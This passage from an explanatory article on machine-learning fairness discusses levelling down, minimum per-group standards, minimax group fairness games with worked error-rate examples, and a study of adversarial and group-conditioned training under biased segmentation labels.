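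Chen, Li and colleagues also tried applying a leading fairness method only to the disadvantaged group. This kept the group's gains and left the advantaged group's predictions unchanged. Overall accuracy was about the same as when the method was applied to everyone, and the overall share of favourable predictions was only 0.01 higher on average. This approach works only if an organisation can make the additional offers and is allowed to treat groups differently at decision time.

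In *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) argue that levelling down is usually indefensible. In their view, people care about disparities in medicine or lending mainly because some groups are badly served, and making another group worse off doesn't help them. They accuse the field of adopting strict egalitarianism by default, since its fairness measures treat equality as valuable even when it benefits nobody. They propose minimum standards for every group instead.

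A multiplier player can enforce such a standard. If the screening test must detect at least 85% of infections in each group but detects only 80% in women, the violation for women is 0.85 − 0.80 = 0.05, and missing more infected men does not reduce it. Cotter and colleagues' business-listing task used constraints of this kind.

The argument is strongest for screening, where detecting one person's disease takes nothing from anyone else. It is weaker when the number of jobs is fixed, because an employer cannot raise one group's hiring rate without lowering another's. Minimum standards can also be impossible to meet with the available data, or meeting them can produce many more false positives.

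### Minimax group fairness

Another reply is to make the worst-served group's error as low as possible. Martinez, Bertran and Sapiro (2020), in *Minimax Pareto Fairness*, and Diana, Gill and colleagues (2021), in *Minimax Group Fairness*, both develop this idea. It leads to another zero-sum game, with payoff

Σ w_g e_g(θ), where every w_g ≥ 0 and the weights add up to 1.

The predictor chooses θ to minimise the weighted sum of the groups' error rates e_g, and the adversary chooses the weights to maximise it. This adversary does not predict group membership or enforce a fairness constraint. Its best response to any model is to put all the weight on the group with the highest error, so the predictor's best strategy is to minimise the highest group error.

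Diana and colleagues' algorithm resembles the one by Agarwal and colleagues. In each round, the predictor trains on the weighted data, and the adversary multiplies each group's weight by exp(η e_g) and rescales the weights to sum to 1. The final classifier draws one of the models at random for each decision. With G groups and exact best responses, the standard analysis shows that after T rounds this classifier's worst group error is within √(ln G / 2T) of the lowest possible, which is 1.9 percentage points for two groups and 1,000 rounds. As in the earlier games, training a neural network does not guarantee an exact best response.

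Take three invented models for a population that is two thirds men:

| Model | Error, men | Error, women | Error, everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 30% | 16.7% |
| B | 25% | 25% | 25.0% |
| C | 15% | 22% | 17.3% |

Ordinary training selects model A. Requiring equal error rates selects model B, which has a higher error rate than model C for both men and women. The minimax game selects C because the adversary shifts weight to women until the predictor cannot lower their error rate any further, and the predictor never gains by raising the error rate of a better-served group.

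Minimax fairness still leaves a 7-point gap in error between men and women in this example, so it may not satisfy a rule that limits differences between groups. It can also make one group much worse off to help another slightly. If a fourth model had an error of 21.5% for men and 21.9% for women, minimax fairness would rank it above C, although men's error would be 6.5 points higher and women's only 0.1 points lower. This matters most when one group's outcomes are inherently hard to predict, because the adversary keeps focusing on that group whatever the model does.

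Diana and colleagues also offer a relaxed version, which minimises overall error while keeping every group's error below a chosen limit. With a limit of 23%, C is again the best of the four models. Another weakness of the minimax objective is that it depends only on the worst-served group's error. Martinez and colleagues address this by requiring a solution in which no group's error can be reduced without increasing another's.

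Small groups are a problem here too, because a few unusual cases can give a small group a high measured error, and the adversary will then give that group more weight because of noise.

### Tests on patients and with biased labels

Yang and colleagues' COVID-19 study shows how hard it can be to tell from a summary measure which group loses accuracy. At Oxford, adversarial training made the true positive rate vary less between ethnic groups. This could have happened because the network found more infections in the worst-served groups or because it missed more in the best-served ones. Its overall performance barely changed, but that doesn't show which happened, because so few of the infected patients were Black or South Asian. To find out, a hospital would need to see each group's true positive rate before and after adversarial training.

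All these calculations also assume that the labels are right. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) tests what happens when the labels are less accurate for one group. The task was to mark the pixels that belong to an object, such as a face or a skin lesion. In the main experiment, the researchers shrank the face outlines for a chosen share of the women and left the men's outlines accurate. They then scored the network against accurate outlines for everyone. The score is the area that the predicted and true regions share, as a percentage of the total area the two cover.

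The table gives the average score, then the gap between the groups in points. The cell images combine two real annotation styles, and the lesion images are grouped by lighter and darker skin. "Group-conditioned" is the paper's own method, described below.

| Training method | Faces, half of women's outlines shrunk | Cells | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.1, gap 5.5 | 91.2, gap 4.4 | 81.7, gap 19.6 |
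| Gradient reversal | 92.4, gap 6.7 | 91.8, gap 3.7 | 80.3, gap 13.9 |
| Group-conditioned | 96.8, gap 0.5 | 91.8, gap 3.6 | 85.8, gap 6.7 |

On faces, the adversary made the model less accurate and less fair. Assuming the average weights both sexes equally, women's score fell by 1.3 points and men's by 0.1, so almost all of the loss fell on women, the group with the bad labels. On skin lesions, the same calculation gives a loss of about 4 points for lighter skin and a gain of 1.5 for darker skin. The paper warns that such methods can cause levelling down and concludes that they do not outperform ordinary training, but its results on cells and lesions are more favourable than that conclusion suggests.

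Adversarial training may have failed on faces because hiding sex makes it harder for the network to confine the error to women's labels, so it may produce compromise outlines for everyone. As the share of shrunken outlines rose from none to all, the distance between the average representations of men and women grew from 7.5 to 19.0, because the network was learning that the two groups had different outlines. The group-conditioned method instead gives the network each person's group during training, then has it outline everyone in the style of the better-labelled group. This requires knowing which group has the better labels.

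Biased labels also distort measurements of fairness. When the researchers raised the share of shrunken outlines from 50% to 75%, the gap measured against the biased outlines fell from 11.4 points to 10.0, while the true gap rose from 5.5 to 17.0. Zhao and Gordon's bound has the same weakness because it counts every disagreement with the recorded outcome as an error, even when the record is wrong.
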